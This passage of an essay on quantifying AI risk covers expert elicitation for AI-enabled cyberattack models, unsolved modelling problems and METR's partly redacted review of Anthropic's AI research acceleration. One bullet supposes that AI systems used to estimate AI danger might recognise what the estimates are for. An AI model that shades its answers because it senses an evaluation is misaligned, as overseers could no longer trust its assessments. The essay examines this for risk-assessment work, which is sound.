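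As a check, the team altered three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending them to a reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a reviewer who catches only half of such errors would still catch all three about one time in eight.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Those nine worked on one risk model, of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, which required 50 estimates from each expert per round. For the other eight risk models, the team used a language model playing five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

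In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage. For the ransomware model, where the team could compare the two panels, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies these estimates, the total would be less than 3% of the human figure if all three quantities were 70% lower. The two panels' actual estimates of how much AI increased the risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

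The published details also let outsiders find mistakes. One human expert gave a value three times lower than the figure without AI, apparently without noticing that figure. In two models, AI seemed to make attacks less damaging. Murray and colleagues think this happened partly because the simulated experts gave ranges that were too narrow and left out the worst cases. Nobody could have noticed this from a single estimate of total damage. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right.

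This method still relies on unexplained judgement. An expert who can explain why the chance of success would rise may not be able to explain why it would rise from 10% to exactly 15%. But the judgement is about something an experiment could test, such as whether novices with an AI assistant break into more systems than novices without one. Splitting the steps further would make them easier to test, but Murray and colleagues warn that it can also make the total less accurate, because a detailed model, like NASA's list of engine parts, leaves out whatever nobody thought to list.

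Jackson and colleagues collected other unsolved problems at a workshop with 22 experts:

- Models usually treat their parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Ten parameters have 45 pairs that might be related, and nobody has the data to estimate so many connections.
- A model covers only the scenarios that its builders chose, so its total may be closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate.
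- Most models describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, while real attackers and defenders keep adapting.
- Using AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems is circular, and becomes more worrying if the systems can tell what the estimates are for.
- Nobody can check a model of a catastrophe against past catastrophes that never happened.

How much these problems matter depends on the decision. A government choosing between two safeguards could rely on models whose damage estimates differ by a factor of ten, as long as they all show the same safeguard preventing more damage. A government that wants to allow a system only if its risk is below a fixed limit needs an estimate of the total risk, and ideally a cautious upper bound. US aviation regulators can set such a limit, of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, because engineers know an aircraft's parts and how they fail.

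The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was more useful for its account of what could go wrong than for its overall estimate of the chance of a catastrophic accident. It was the first large-scale use of probabilistic methods to make such an estimate. Reviewers later found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, a small leak and a series of operator mistakes partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk.

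### When the reasons exist but the public can't see them

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

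Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended on the missing evidence. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

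Outsiders can examine part of the case. On an index of test results, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the gap, which readers can judge for themselves. The hidden evidence is harder to weigh. METR's overall estimate is close to the public 1.9. This could mean that the hidden evidence separately pointed to about two, or that it was too mixed to move METR away from the index. The hidden evidence should add to a reader's confidence in the first case, but hardly at all in the second. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the second case is quite possible.

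A reviewer's endorsement is stronger evidence that a claim is sound if the reviewer rarely endorses unsound claims. If a reviewer endorses 90% of sound claims but also 80% of unsound ones, an endorsement should raise a reader's estimate of the chance that a claim is sound from 50% to only 53%.

METR's earlier reviews are useful evidence that it does not simply approve whatever it sees. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research with catastrophic results was very low. METR, which saw non-public material on that occasion too, found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. In November METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought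 they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

The private evidence can also show that a public summary sounds too certain. In its public report in August, Anthropic described the gain in research speed from AI as large but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was accurate, but "about two" would have told readers more. They learned this only because an outsider had read both versions.

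Such a reviewer can provide only so much. After an earlier review, METR said that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game them. An endorsement also doesn't let readers build on the argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's finding puts fully self-improving AI systems less than a year away. Whether the extrapolation holds depends on why progress sped up and what might slow it down. Some of the best evidence about that may be in the parts Anthropic removed.

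For a public decision, it also matters who can't see the reasons. If a government restricted Anthropic because of METR's findings, the company could hardly object to the secrecy, since it chose to withhold the evidence. A smaller developer under the same rule could object, as could people who want stricter rules and can't tell whether the hidden evidence supports them. Jackson and colleagues suggest tiered disclosure, with general findings made public and sensitive details shared only with trusted technical bodies. They add that the structure of a risk model is often more useful and less dangerous to share than its exact values. The smaller developer could then at least learn which steps in the risk model the rule was meant to interrupt, and a second reviewer with full access could check whether METR had read the evidence correctly.
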